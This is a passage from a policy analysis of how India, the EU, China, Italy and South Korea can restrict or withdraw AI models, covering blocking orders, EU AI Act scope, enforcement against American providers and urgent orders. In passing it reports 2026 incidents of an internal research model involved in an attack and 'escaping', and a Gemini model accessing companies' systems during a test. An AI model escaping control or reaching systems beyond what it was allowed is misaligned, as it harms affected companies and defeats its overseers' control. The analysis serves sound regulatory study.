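The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before the status reports were due. The second version removed the permission and status report requirements, kept most of the rest, and widened some duties.

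| Duty | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable models | Required | Dropped |
| Status report within 15 days | Required | Dropped, though companies had to comply immediately |
| Warning that a model's output may be wrong | Required | Kept |
| Labels or identifiers on possible deepfakes and misinformation | Had to identify the intermediary or the first creator | Kept, and extended to whoever later altered the material |
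| Preventing unlawful content | Under the IT Act and IT Rules | Kept, and extended to content that any other law prohibits |
| Preventing bias, discrimination and threats to elections | Required | Kept |
| Telling users the consequences of unlawful posts | Required | Kept |

A developer could now release an unreliable model without government approval, as long as it warned users. The new text did not include the ministers' exemptions and still did not define the key terms. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* welcomed the change but questioned whether the ministry could enforce this version either, since its legal basis was still unclear. AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding, and Vaishnaw had already told the media that the first one was not binding.

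The ministry reversed itself quickly, which Nachiappan treats as evidence of a nimble government, but the ministry could have avoided the problem by consulting companies and lawyers before it issued the advisory. Industry pressure was probably the immediate reason for the withdrawal, because no court had ruled on the requirement. The requirement was harder to defend against that pressure because it had no legal basis. When companies asked who had to apply and under what power, ministers could not point to a statute and gave answers that did not match the advisory's text.

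The episode is weak evidence about approval schemes in general, because India never ran one. No company is publicly known to have received or been refused permission in the two weeks before India withdrew the requirement. By contrast, China's filing procedure works much like a licence and has been in place since 2023. US bills that would require approval would at least give the requirement a statutory basis.

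### Blocking orders under section 69A

India's strongest enforceable power over online services is section 69A of the IT Act. It lets the central government order an intermediary or government agency to block public access to information on any computer. The government can do this if it considers it necessary or expedient to protect India's sovereignty, defence, state security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain related crimes. It must record its reasons in writing. If an intermediary disobeys, it can be fined and its responsible staff can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

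The Blocking Rules of 2009 set out the procedure:

- A government body sends a request to a designated officer, who puts it to a committee of officials from several ministries and the national cybersecurity agency.
- The officer must try to identify the person or intermediary responsible for the information and give them at least 48 hours to reply.
- The committee makes a recommendation, and the IT ministry's top civil servant decides whether to approve a block.
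- In an emergency, that official can order a block without a hearing, but the committee must consider the case within 48 hours.

The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in *Shreya Singhal* (2015), partly because of these safeguards. But the rules also require officials to keep requests and the action taken on them confidential, which makes the safeguards less useful in practice because a company may struggle to challenge an order it has not seen.

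The government could almost certainly use Section 69A to block an AI service. The Act defines information to include data, software and computer programs, and the government has used the section against whole apps. In June 2020, it blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, citing threats to sovereignty and security. It could order internet providers and app stores to cut off a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot's developer counts as an intermediary. An order could also block a web page that offers a model's weights, but it could not remove copies people already have.

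The section's grounds for blocking suit some dangerous models better than privacy law does. If the government had evidence that a chatbot was helping people attack the power grid, it could cite state security without showing that the provider had mishandled data. But it could not block a model merely because the model was under-tested or unreliable. The government would also have struggled to justify a block over Gemini's answer about Modi, because criticism of a prime minister does not in itself threaten public order.

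Section 69A covers access "by the public", so it is unclear whether the government could use it to stop a business from reaching a model through a private connection. It also does not let the government order a developer to test or retrain a model, although officials could offer to lift a block in return for changes.

Section 79 is a second, less direct route. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes it from section 69A as the route aimed at unlawful content. An intermediary that does not remove such content after the authorities notify it can lose its legal protection. This works for a post that stays online but poorly for a chatbot, which can give a similar answer to the next person who asks.

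The government took this softer approach to sexual images made with Grok. On 2 January 2026, the IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done and told it to review Grok's safeguards, or risk losing its protection. X removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts. Unlike Indonesia and Malaysia, India did not block Grok, and the government is not known to have used section 69A against any leading chatbot.

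### India's position in late 2026

The November 2025 guidelines recommended regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", but called for amendments to the IT Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. In December, the government repeated to Parliament that a single law across all sectors was unnecessary for the time being.

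India gave part of the 2024 advisories legal force through amendments to the IT Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes the amendments as the country's first binding duties specific to AI. Intermediaries whose tools create realistic synthetic images, audio or video must label the results, embed a permanent identifier and take technical measures to prevent unlawful material. Platforms must also remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The duties do not require permission to launch a model. They also do not cover text, so they would not have applied to Gemini's written answer in 2024.

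A further draft, published on 30 March 2026, would make the ministry's advisories binding on intermediaries. Those that disobeyed could lose their protection under section 79, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). The digital-rights group SFLC.in, in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* rules, warned that an advisory like the one on AI would be binding if the ministry issued it after the change. It objected that the ministry could create new duties this way without putting them before Parliament, which it must do with formal rules. According to ThePrint, the Internet Freedom Foundation, another Indian digital-rights group, argued that the IT Act gives the ministry no power to make such instruments binding.

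The draft would probably not have given the 2024 permission requirement legal force. It requires the ministry to state each advisory's legal basis and keep the advisory consistent with the Act, and the ministry could not have named a provision that required approval for AI models. But the draft would have made the labelling and content duties much easier to enforce. In August, an official said the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the draft (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)). The ministry does not appear to have done so by early December.

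The government has meanwhile changed its mind about a separate AI law. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said in July that the time for one had probably come (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Later that month, he cited US controls on access to certain frontier models as a sign of how much thinking had changed (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

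On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and said safety would be its most important subject. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay. Without a paper or a bill, it is unclear whether the planned law would let the government approve, suspend or withdraw a model.

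## How far an order can reach a model developed in the United States

American companies train most of the frontier models that a foreign government might want to restrict. Whether a foreign order could stop one of these models depends on whether the law covers the model, what the order can require, and whether anyone can enforce it. The EU's AI Act covers American models on sale there. But withdrawing a model under the Act ends its supply only in the EU, and depends heavily on the provider's cooperation.

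### Placing an American model on the EU market

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The provision reaches further for AI systems than for models.

| Situation | General-purpose model | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplies it to customers in the EU | The Act applies | The Act applies |
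| Only its developer uses it, in the EU | Disputed | The Act applies once the developer puts it into service |
| It runs outside the EU, but someone uses its output in the EU | No specific rule | The Act applies |

A developer can place a model on the EU market without having any European customers. Suppose it supplies the model only to an American software company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the model is on the EU market as soon as the app is. The developer counts as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including in other companies' products. If the developer has ruled this out, the software company becomes the provider instead.

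Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, published in September 2024, shows how hard it can be to meet that condition. Meta did not grant people and companies based in the EU rights to the models that process images, but it still let end users there use products built on them. That exclusion would probably be too narrow under the guidelines, because it left the EU market open to those products.

### Models that stay in-house

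The incidents of summer 2026 raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, quotes this finding and argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. The answer also matters for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

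Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The Act's text gives this reading good support. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before release.

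Recital 97, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which suggests that frontier models do not get this exemption. But the sentence after that excludes models used solely for research before their release. A recital cannot override the Act's articles.

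Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a way to bring in-house models within the Act through the rules on systems:

1. A company that uses a frontier model internally normally adds tools, permissions and an interface, which turn it into an AI system.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union".
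3. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Pistillo adds that excluding in-house general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones. The argument applies only if the company uses the system in the EU, so it covers a coding agent that staff use in Dublin but not one confined to a laboratory in San Francisco. It also relies on a recital to extend the meaning of "placing on the market", which the Act defines as supply in the course of business.

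Lawyers who contest the Act's reach also cite its scientific research exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because it covers only models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. A general-purpose model that a company hopes to turn into a product would be unlikely to qualify.

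The exclusion of testing in Article 2(8) is a better defence. In its summary of the memorandum, Apollo Research accepts that experiments and training before any deployment, even an internal one, fall outside the Act. Pistillo's argument therefore does not help the Commission if OpenAI was only testing its research model in July, but if employees already used it for everyday work, OpenAI had arguably put it into service.

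### The Commission's escape argument

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU.

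In *Intel* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can reach conduct abroad if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. But the AI Act's scope for models depends on supply rather than effects. A model that breaks into a company's servers harms that company even though no one supplied the model to it. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

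The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on it. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

The Commission has a better argument in its guidelines, where it considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that gives a model its general abilities (European Commission, 2025). Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce its risks throughout that lifecycle. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat the two as one. The tests would then have taken place after the model was placed on the market, and Article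 2(8) would not apply.

The lifecycle argument could also work if a company tests a model first and sells it in the EU later. One duty can already begin before release, since providers may have to notify the Commission before training ends that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. But a company becomes a provider under the Act only by placing a model on the market, so it could argue that it had no enforceable duties during the tests. The Commission had said it would clarify the duties that apply during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

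The Commission therefore has a reasonable case when a tested model shares its pre-training run with a product on the EU market. Its case is weak when a research model has no such link and never leaves an American laboratory. The EU courts have not ruled on either situation. A ruling in the Commission's favour would matter for requests for information, evaluations, fines and measures to reduce risk, but a withdrawal would have no effect on a model that nobody supplies in the EU.

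### What an order can require

The EU AI Act defines "making available on the market" as supply on the EU market, so a withdrawal under Article 93 ends supply there. The provider keeps the weights and can go on training the model, using it for research in the United States and selling it in Britain or Japan.

The Commission's power under Article 93 to request that a provider "recall the model" probably does not extend worldwide. The Commission could argue that it does, because the article mentions no territory. However, in *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide, partly because nothing in the text showed that the legislators had intended this. Nothing in Article 93 shows such an intention either.

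Milder measures can have more effect in the United States than a withdrawal. If an evaluation raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could ask a provider to protect a model's weights better against theft. The provider would have to improve security everywhere it keeps the weights, since copies outside Europe could otherwise still be stolen. A request to isolate risky tests would likewise change how the company works in California. The provider could object that the EU was regulating its conduct abroad. The Commission could answer that the provider took on these duties when it chose to sell the model in the EU, and that it could avoid them by not selling there.

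The broad definition of a model also helps the Commission deal with successor models. If a provider withdrew a model, retrained it lightly and released it in the EU under a new name, the guidelines would treat it as the same model because it came from the same pre-training run. A model from a new pre-training run would count as a different model, and the Commission would have to make a separate request.

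### An EU withdrawal in practice

Suppose an American company agrees to withdraw a hosted model from the EU. It blocks requests from internet addresses in the 27 member states, refuses EU billing addresses and disables API access for EU customers. Its chatbot in the EU switches to an older model. Customers in London and Zurich notice no change, because neither city is in the EU.

Some Europeans would get around the block. A user in Lyon could connect through a virtual private network and pay with a foreign card, and Article 93 would not make this unlawful, because it creates duties only for providers. The relay platforms in China show how large the trade in blocked access can become, but demand in Europe would probably be smaller, because Europeans could switch to another frontier model. The Act does not specify how effective a block must be. A provider that kept accepting obviously European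 customers would still be supplying the EU market, but a few users with disguised locations would probably not put it in breach.

European firms often use a model through a cloud company rather than directly from its developer. The guidelines count supply through a cloud service as placing a model on the market, so the developer would have to get the cloud company to stop offering the withdrawn model to EU customers. If an insurer in Munich used the model through a data centre in Frankfurt, sending its requests to a data centre in Virginia instead would not satisfy the order, because the insurer would still be using the model in the EU.

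The insurer's American subsidiary could keep using the model for American claims. If it also used the model to assess European claims and sent the results to Munich, the Act's rules on AI systems could apply, because staff there would be using the output in the EU. But those rules would not necessarily forbid this, and the withdrawal would bind only the model's provider.

A model withdrawn from the EU could also still reach European customers through American software companies that use it in their products. To prevent this, the developer would have to change its contracts to rule out use in the EU. If a software company ignored the new terms and kept the model in its European product, the guidelines suggest that the company would become the model's provider. The Commission would then have to send it a separate request.

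If the developer had also published an open-weight version of the model, it could delete the files from its own page, but a hosting company in Paris that had already downloaded them could go on selling access. The Commission might argue that, once the developer has excluded the EU market, any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the model's provider. However, that part of the guidelines concerns models first supplied outside the EU, and applying it to files that a French company lawfully downloaded before the withdrawal would be hard to justify. It also would not cover private users who run the model at home.

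### Enforcing an order against an American company

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. Article 54 of the AI Act exempts open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. The office can write to the representative instead of the provider's headquarters. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why.

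The representative makes the provider easier to contact but gives the Commission little leverage over it. A law firm or small agency acting as representative cannot switch off a model in Virginia, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only providers, not their representatives.

European subsidiaries and customers matter more, because the Commission can collect fines through them. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national authorities enforce these fines through their ordinary procedures and check only that the Commission's decision is authentic. Depending on national law, they could seize money in a provider's bank accounts or payments that its customers owe.

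The Commission would need to choose carefully which company to address. An American parent and its Irish subsidiary are separate companies, so a fine against the parent alone does not automatically let officials collect it from the subsidiary. In competition law, the Commission can hold both liable as parts of a single "undertaking". The AI Act imposes its duties on the "provider", and it is not settled whether that wording lets the Commission do the same.

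Collecting a fine in the United States would be much harder, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Between 2022 and 2024, privacy authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed more than €90 million in fines and late-payment penalties on Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. Clearview had no office in the EU, and none of the authorities is publicly known to have collected the money. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have European offices and paying customers, so they could not ignore a fine as easily. But if a company left the EU altogether, the Commission would have little to seize.

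Collecting a fine does not stop a model, and Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission have the model blocked. The AI Office could in principle use its product-law powers to have access to a chatbot's website restricted, but it would have to rely on the rules for systems, and most of those rules do not yet apply to general chatbots.

China relies on blocking rather than fines against services from abroad. Article 20 of its Interim Measures provides for technical measures against them, and the authorities already control the country's main connections to the global internet. Their filtering system, the Great Firewall, can return false addresses for a website or cut connections to its servers. Blocking does not require an American court, a local subsidiary or OpenAI's cooperation. But it has not stopped people from reaching American models through relay servers, and it has no effect on the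 models themselves.

The EU could not copy this approach under the AI Act alone. The EU's open-internet rules generally bar internet providers from blocking lawful content and services unless the law requires it. The Commission would need a clear legal basis and the cooperation of network companies in 27 countries.

### American retaliation

A request to withdraw an American frontier model could also start a trade dispute. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs and other responses to foreign rules and fines aimed at American technology companies. In August, he threatened to impose additional tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes and regulations, and to limit exports of American chips to them. European AI companies depend heavily on those chips, so export limits could hurt them more than tariffs would.

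The threats became more specific after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025. Eleven days later, the Office of the US Trade Representative named nine companies, including SAP, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States if the EU continued its policies. The US State Department then announced visa bans on the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

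In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The president can still use other laws, and Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the most obvious basis for retaliating against digital rules because it covers unfair foreign practices and allows restrictions on services as well as tariffs. It requires an investigation first, which would give the two sides time to negotiate.

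These threats mostly concerned digital taxes, competition law and online content rather than the AI Act's rules on frontier models. The US government may find it harder to portray EU action over the summer incidents as an attack on American companies, because its own regulators are investigating the same events. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. But a foreign order to stop selling a leading product is harder to accept than a domestic investigation. The Commission has not yet requested a withdrawal, so nobody knows how the United States would respond to one.

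Past cases suggest that trade pressure delays EU enforcement more than it prevents it. In September 2025, the Commission reportedly postponed a €2.95 billion fine against Google because its trade commissioner was worried about tariffs, but it imposed the fine within days. In December 2026, it was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic despite a year of threats. The EU would find it harder to order a withdrawal under such pressure, because it would face immediate disruption to European customers as well as any retaliation.

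### When a European order changes a model everywhere

An order that applies only in the EU can have effects elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect": companies that want to sell in the EU often adopt its rules worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* makes the related argument that the EU's influence lies in making compliance the easiest option.

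A European order should have the most effect outside Europe when the fix involves training or security. Training a frontier model is expensive, so providers would not want to maintain a separate European version. If the European Commission asked for a model that was less willing to help with cyberattacks, the provider would probably retrain it once and use the new version everywhere.

Earlier cases support this to some extent. In April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let users in all countries keep their conversations out of training. It did not attribute the change to the Italian order, but the timing suggests a connection. During the Grok dispute in January 2026, X limited Grok's edits to photographs of real people for everyone using the Grok account on X, not just users in the countries that had blocked Grok.

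But X also limited some image generation only in countries where it was illegal. Hosted services can easily set regional limits like this, because a filter, an age check or a missing feature can apply in one region without any change to the weights. A provider can also hold a model back from the EU until its next release, as several American companies have done with AI features. When models last only a few months, the provider may lose less by waiting than by retraining. A provider short of computing power can also serve customers elsewhere with the capacity Europeans would have used.

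If the EU's AI Office published evidence that a model was dangerous, regulators elsewhere might also restrict it under their own laws, which would make it harder for the provider to keep selling the model unchanged. However, according to Tech Policy Press, without agreed methods for testing models, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not simply reuse an evaluation made for the AI Office.

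## Speed against due process: one case under each procedure

A regulator that learns of a dangerous model can act immediately on what it knows or check the evidence first. Procedures in the EU, China, Italy and South Korea balance speed and checking differently. This section takes one hypothetical case through each procedure to illustrate how much they differ.

### The invented case

This case is invented. On Monday, day 0, a security firm sends the regulator test records for a hosted model that has been on sale for two months. The model broke into six of ten test networks without human help, given only a company's web address. A second firm has repeated one of the break-ins. The provider answers that nobody was defending the test networks and that its filters would block most such requests from ordinary customers. Nobody has reported a real attack.

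The provider is American and has an Irish subsidiary. It trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, enough to meet the computing thresholds in the EU and South Korea. For China, the facts are the same except that the provider is Chinese and has a public chatbot, because the leading American models are not officially sold there.

In the table, "law" marks a time that follows from a legal text, "seen" marks a time from a past case, and "estimate" marks a rough guess at how long officials would need to check the evidence and draft an order.

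| Procedure | Trigger met? | Who signs | Shortest lawful time | Likely time | Provider heard | Who can lift the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 93 | Arguably, but disputed without an evaluation | The Commission | Day 15 with the normal hearing, day 0 if too urgent for one (law) | Two to four months, with an evaluation (estimate) | Before, unless urgent | The Commission or the EU courts |
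| EU interim measure | Yes, if the provider appears to have broken the AI Act | The Commission | Day 0 (law) | Three to ten days (estimate) | Probably after | The Commission or the EU courts |
| Chinese suspension | Yes, under the deep synthesis rules | The CAC or another competent authority | Day 0 as a corrective step, day 8 as a penalty (law) | One to three days (estimate) | Before a penalty; no hearing right for a corrective step | The authority, a reviewing body or a court |
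| Urgent Italian privacy order | No, not on these facts | The Garante's president or its board | Day 0 (law) | Two to ten days (seen) | After | The Garante or an Italian court |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Only once the ministry confirms a breach | The Minister of Science and ICT | Ten days after the ministry proposes the order, or none if public safety is at stake (law) | One to three months (estimate) | Before, unless urgent | The ministry or a court |

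### The two European routes

The hearing determines how soon the Commission can make an ordinary request. If the Commission writes to the provider on Monday, day 0, the ten working days start on Tuesday and end on Monday, day 14, so the request can follow on day 15. The Commission could skip the wait by citing urgency, but it would then be asking for a withdrawal based on other people's tests. An evaluation would make the request much easier to defend, but it is estimated to take months because the AI Office would have to consult the AI Board, get access to the model and run its own tests. The Commission's slow start with OpenAI and Anthropic gives no reason to expect a faster evaluation.

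An interim measure needs no evaluation. The possible attacks make the case urgent, so the harder condition to meet is apparent infringement. That depends mainly on whether the provider had properly tested the model against whole networks.

The Commission's speed has varied widely in past cases. In the 2024 TikTok Lite case, it gave the company two days to respond to a threat to suspend its rewards programme. It has been much slower in competition law. In 2019, it took 112 days after opening its case against the chipmaker Broadcom to order interim measures. The estimate of three to ten days assumes that the Commission would treat possible attacks on company networks more like the TikTok Lite case.

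### China, Italy and South Korea

Under China's deep synthesis rules, regulators can suspend services over a relatively large information-security risk, without a waiting period and without having to show that the provider broke a rule. If the authority treated the suspension as a penalty, the provider would have five working days to ask for a hearing. The order could then come on day 8 if the provider did not ask, and more than a week later if it did. No Chinese regulator is known to have suspended a leading model over a dangerous ability, so even the short estimate depends on officials wanting to use the power this way.

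Italy has acted fastest in the past, but its procedure suits this case least, because the ability to break into networks does not in itself breach privacy law. If the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, relied on some other breach, the provider could restore the model by fixing that breach. Because the provider has a base in Ireland, an urgent Italian order could last three months at most.

The ChatGPT case is an example of a hearing held after the order. OpenAI's managers spoke to the Garante six days after its president signed the order, and the company then asked the Garante to lift it. In a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the president had acted without his colleagues on grounds of exceptional urgency, and that he had not explained the urgency in the order.

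Accounts differ on when South Korea's science ministry can order a halt. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's overview, states that the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety. On that reading, the ministry could act on the test records. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a think tank's analysis, states that the ministry can order a halt only to non-compliant practices, and only after confirming a violation. The second account is closer to Article 40 of the Act, which ties orders to a breach.

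The ministry could at least start quickly. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that a suspected violation, a report or a complaint is enough to open an investigation, so the security firm's records would be enough. But the ministry has promised to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, so it would have to depart from its own policy to investigate in time to prevent an attack.

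### Why a regulator might act first

Attacks on computer networks can do most of their damage before officials have reviewed the evidence. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and a White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion. NotPetya did not use AI, but a model that can break into networks unaided could let many more people attempt something similar at the same time. Action taken after a fifteen-day wait would do little to help the first victims.

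Stopping a hosted model is also easier to undo than the theft of data or the wrecking of machines, because the provider can restore access within hours.

The American legal scholar John Leubsdorf gave this reasoning a general form in a 1978 article on preliminary injunctions. He argued that a court that must act before it knows who is right should aim to minimise the irreparable loss from a mistake. In *American Hospital Supply* (1986), the US judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula. Adapted to AI, it favours an order if

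p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the model is as dangerous as the evidence suggests, H is the irreparable harm from leaving a dangerous model on sale, and C is the irreparable harm from suspending a safe one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that H is €200 million a day and C is €20 million a day. The regulator should then suspend the model if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that the evidence is right.

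The formula explains why an interim order can be reasonable on evidence that would never justify a fine. It settles little in practice, because the regulator and the provider will disagree about these three numbers. If a regulator imagines a large enough catastrophe, even a tiny probability seems to justify an order. EU law does not go that far. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that the EU institutions may act before scientists have settled whether a risk is real, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

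### Why a regulator might wait

The provider in the invented case has a credible answer to the evidence. A model that breaks into undefended test networks might fail against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion. The testers may also have used special tools or an account without the usual filters. But a filter that stops an ordinary customer may not stop a determined one. The regulator could partly settle this by repeating the tests with active defenders and a normal customer account. That might take a week or two, so a short delay would give the regulator a good deal of information.

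Urgent warnings can be wrong. In May 2011, Hamburg's health authority linked a deadly *E. coli* outbreak to Spanish cucumbers. Within days, tests showed that the bacteria on the cucumbers were a different strain, and investigators later traced the outbreak to sprouts. By then, Spanish exporters had estimated their losses at about €200 million a week. Like the regulator in the invented case, the authority had real test results, but it inferred too much from them.

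The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of suddenly losing a chatbot by comparing programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe after the 2023 order against ChatGPT. Their first paper, which covered more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy turned to tools for getting around the block. Their later paper, which covered 36,000 users, found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

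These results suggest that most people cope with losing a chatbot for a few weeks. But in early 2023 few businesses had built their operations on one. A hospital software firm that runs on the model today might need weeks to test a replacement. It would also struggle to recover its losses, since the EU pays damages for an unlawful act only if the breach of law was sufficiently serious.

Vague powers also carry a political risk. The clearest example is India's 2024 permission requirement, which followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister. Officials can abuse the word "urgent" too, because those who claim urgency usually act before anyone can contradict them. These risks are a reason to define the trigger narrowly, for instance as a tested ability to cause a particular kind of harm. They are a weaker reason for a long procedure, because a government that wants to punish a company can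 usually wait.

### How often urgent orders fail

Too few urgent orders have been made against AI services to calculate a reversal rate. No court is known to have overturned the Italian orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek or the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on Grok. This does not show that the orders were right, because courts had little time to rule on three of the four, which ended within a month, once the company had made changes.

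Urgent orders in other fields have a mixed record:

- In 2001, the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to license its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data to competitors. A judge suspended the order within six weeks, and the Commission withdrew it in 2003.
- In 2019, it ordered Broadcom to stop applying certain exclusivity terms. The case ended in a settlement a year later.
- In 2021, it ordered the biotechnology company Illumina to keep its new subsidiary Grail separate. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the Commission had no power to review the merger at all, and the Commission withdrew the order.
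- In 2021, Hamburg's privacy authority banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The European Data Protection Board declined to order final measures, and the ban lapsed after three months.
- In 2023, Norway's privacy authority temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising. A court in Oslo refused to stop the ban, and the Board had it extended across the European Economic Area.

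These are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, but in them, disputes about the authority's powers or the need for urgency undermined the failed orders more than factual errors did. *Illumina* is a worrying precedent for the EU's interim power over AI models because the legal basis of that power is also disputed, so the Commission could be right about the danger and still lose in court years later.

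Longer procedures can fail in the same way. The Garante fined OpenAI about nineteen months after its urgent order. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. In the same week as the annulment, a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A few days spent checking the legal basis may therefore protect an urgent order better than several more weeks of collecting facts.

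### Designs that ease the conflict

A short time limit on an order reduces the harm from a mistake without delaying the order. In US federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts at most 14 days, and the court can normally extend it once for the same period. The applicant's lawyer must also explain why there was no time to give notice, a requirement that would have answered Blengino's complaint about the ChatGPT order. Of the five procedures in the table, only the Italian one has a fixed time limit, which applies only because the provider has an EU base.

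Without such a limit, a provisional order can easily become permanent. The Garante issued its DeepSeek ban "pending the completion of the necessary investigation", and the ban was still in force more than a year later. But with expiry dates, officials may renew orders automatically, or miss a deadline and let a dangerous model return. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help prevent automatic renewals, but it could make it more likely that an order lapses while the model is still dangerous, for instance if the provider was slow to give evaluators access. An exception for providers that obstruct the evaluation would deal with that.

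A hearing within two or three days of the order would catch simple errors, such as a test on the wrong version of the model. The TikTok Lite deadline shows that a large company can respond that fast. The European Commission could adopt this practice without new legislation, because its implementing regulation already requires it to weigh the right to be heard against the need for speed when it sets deadlines. Customers that depend on the model should also be able to submit evidence, since they know best what a shutdown would disrupt. A hearing that early can't resolve a real dispute about capabilities, so the order would still need an expiry date.

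Arranging evaluation access before an emergency would save the most time. If the AI Office had already tested the model at release, it could repeat the security firm's tests on day 0 or day 1 and compare the results with those from release. Some form of standing access seems possible, because the European Commission's regulation also provides for real-time information through an API and lets the Commission decide how long the connection lasts. But each connection gives thieves another way in, and the office has few specialists. It would probably have to limit standing access to a few of the most capable models and repeat its tests after major updates.

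A regulator can justify a partial restriction on much weaker evidence than a full suspension. Suppose the provider can switch off the tools that let the model run commands on other computers, and that this would prevent 80% of the harm in the earlier example at a cost of €2 million a day. By Leubsdorf's reasoning, the regulator should order at least this if it sees more than about a 1% chance that the evidence is right. Suspending the whole model would prevent the remaining 20% but cost another €18 million a day, so it makes sense only above about 31%. Most disputed cases would probably fall between those two figures.

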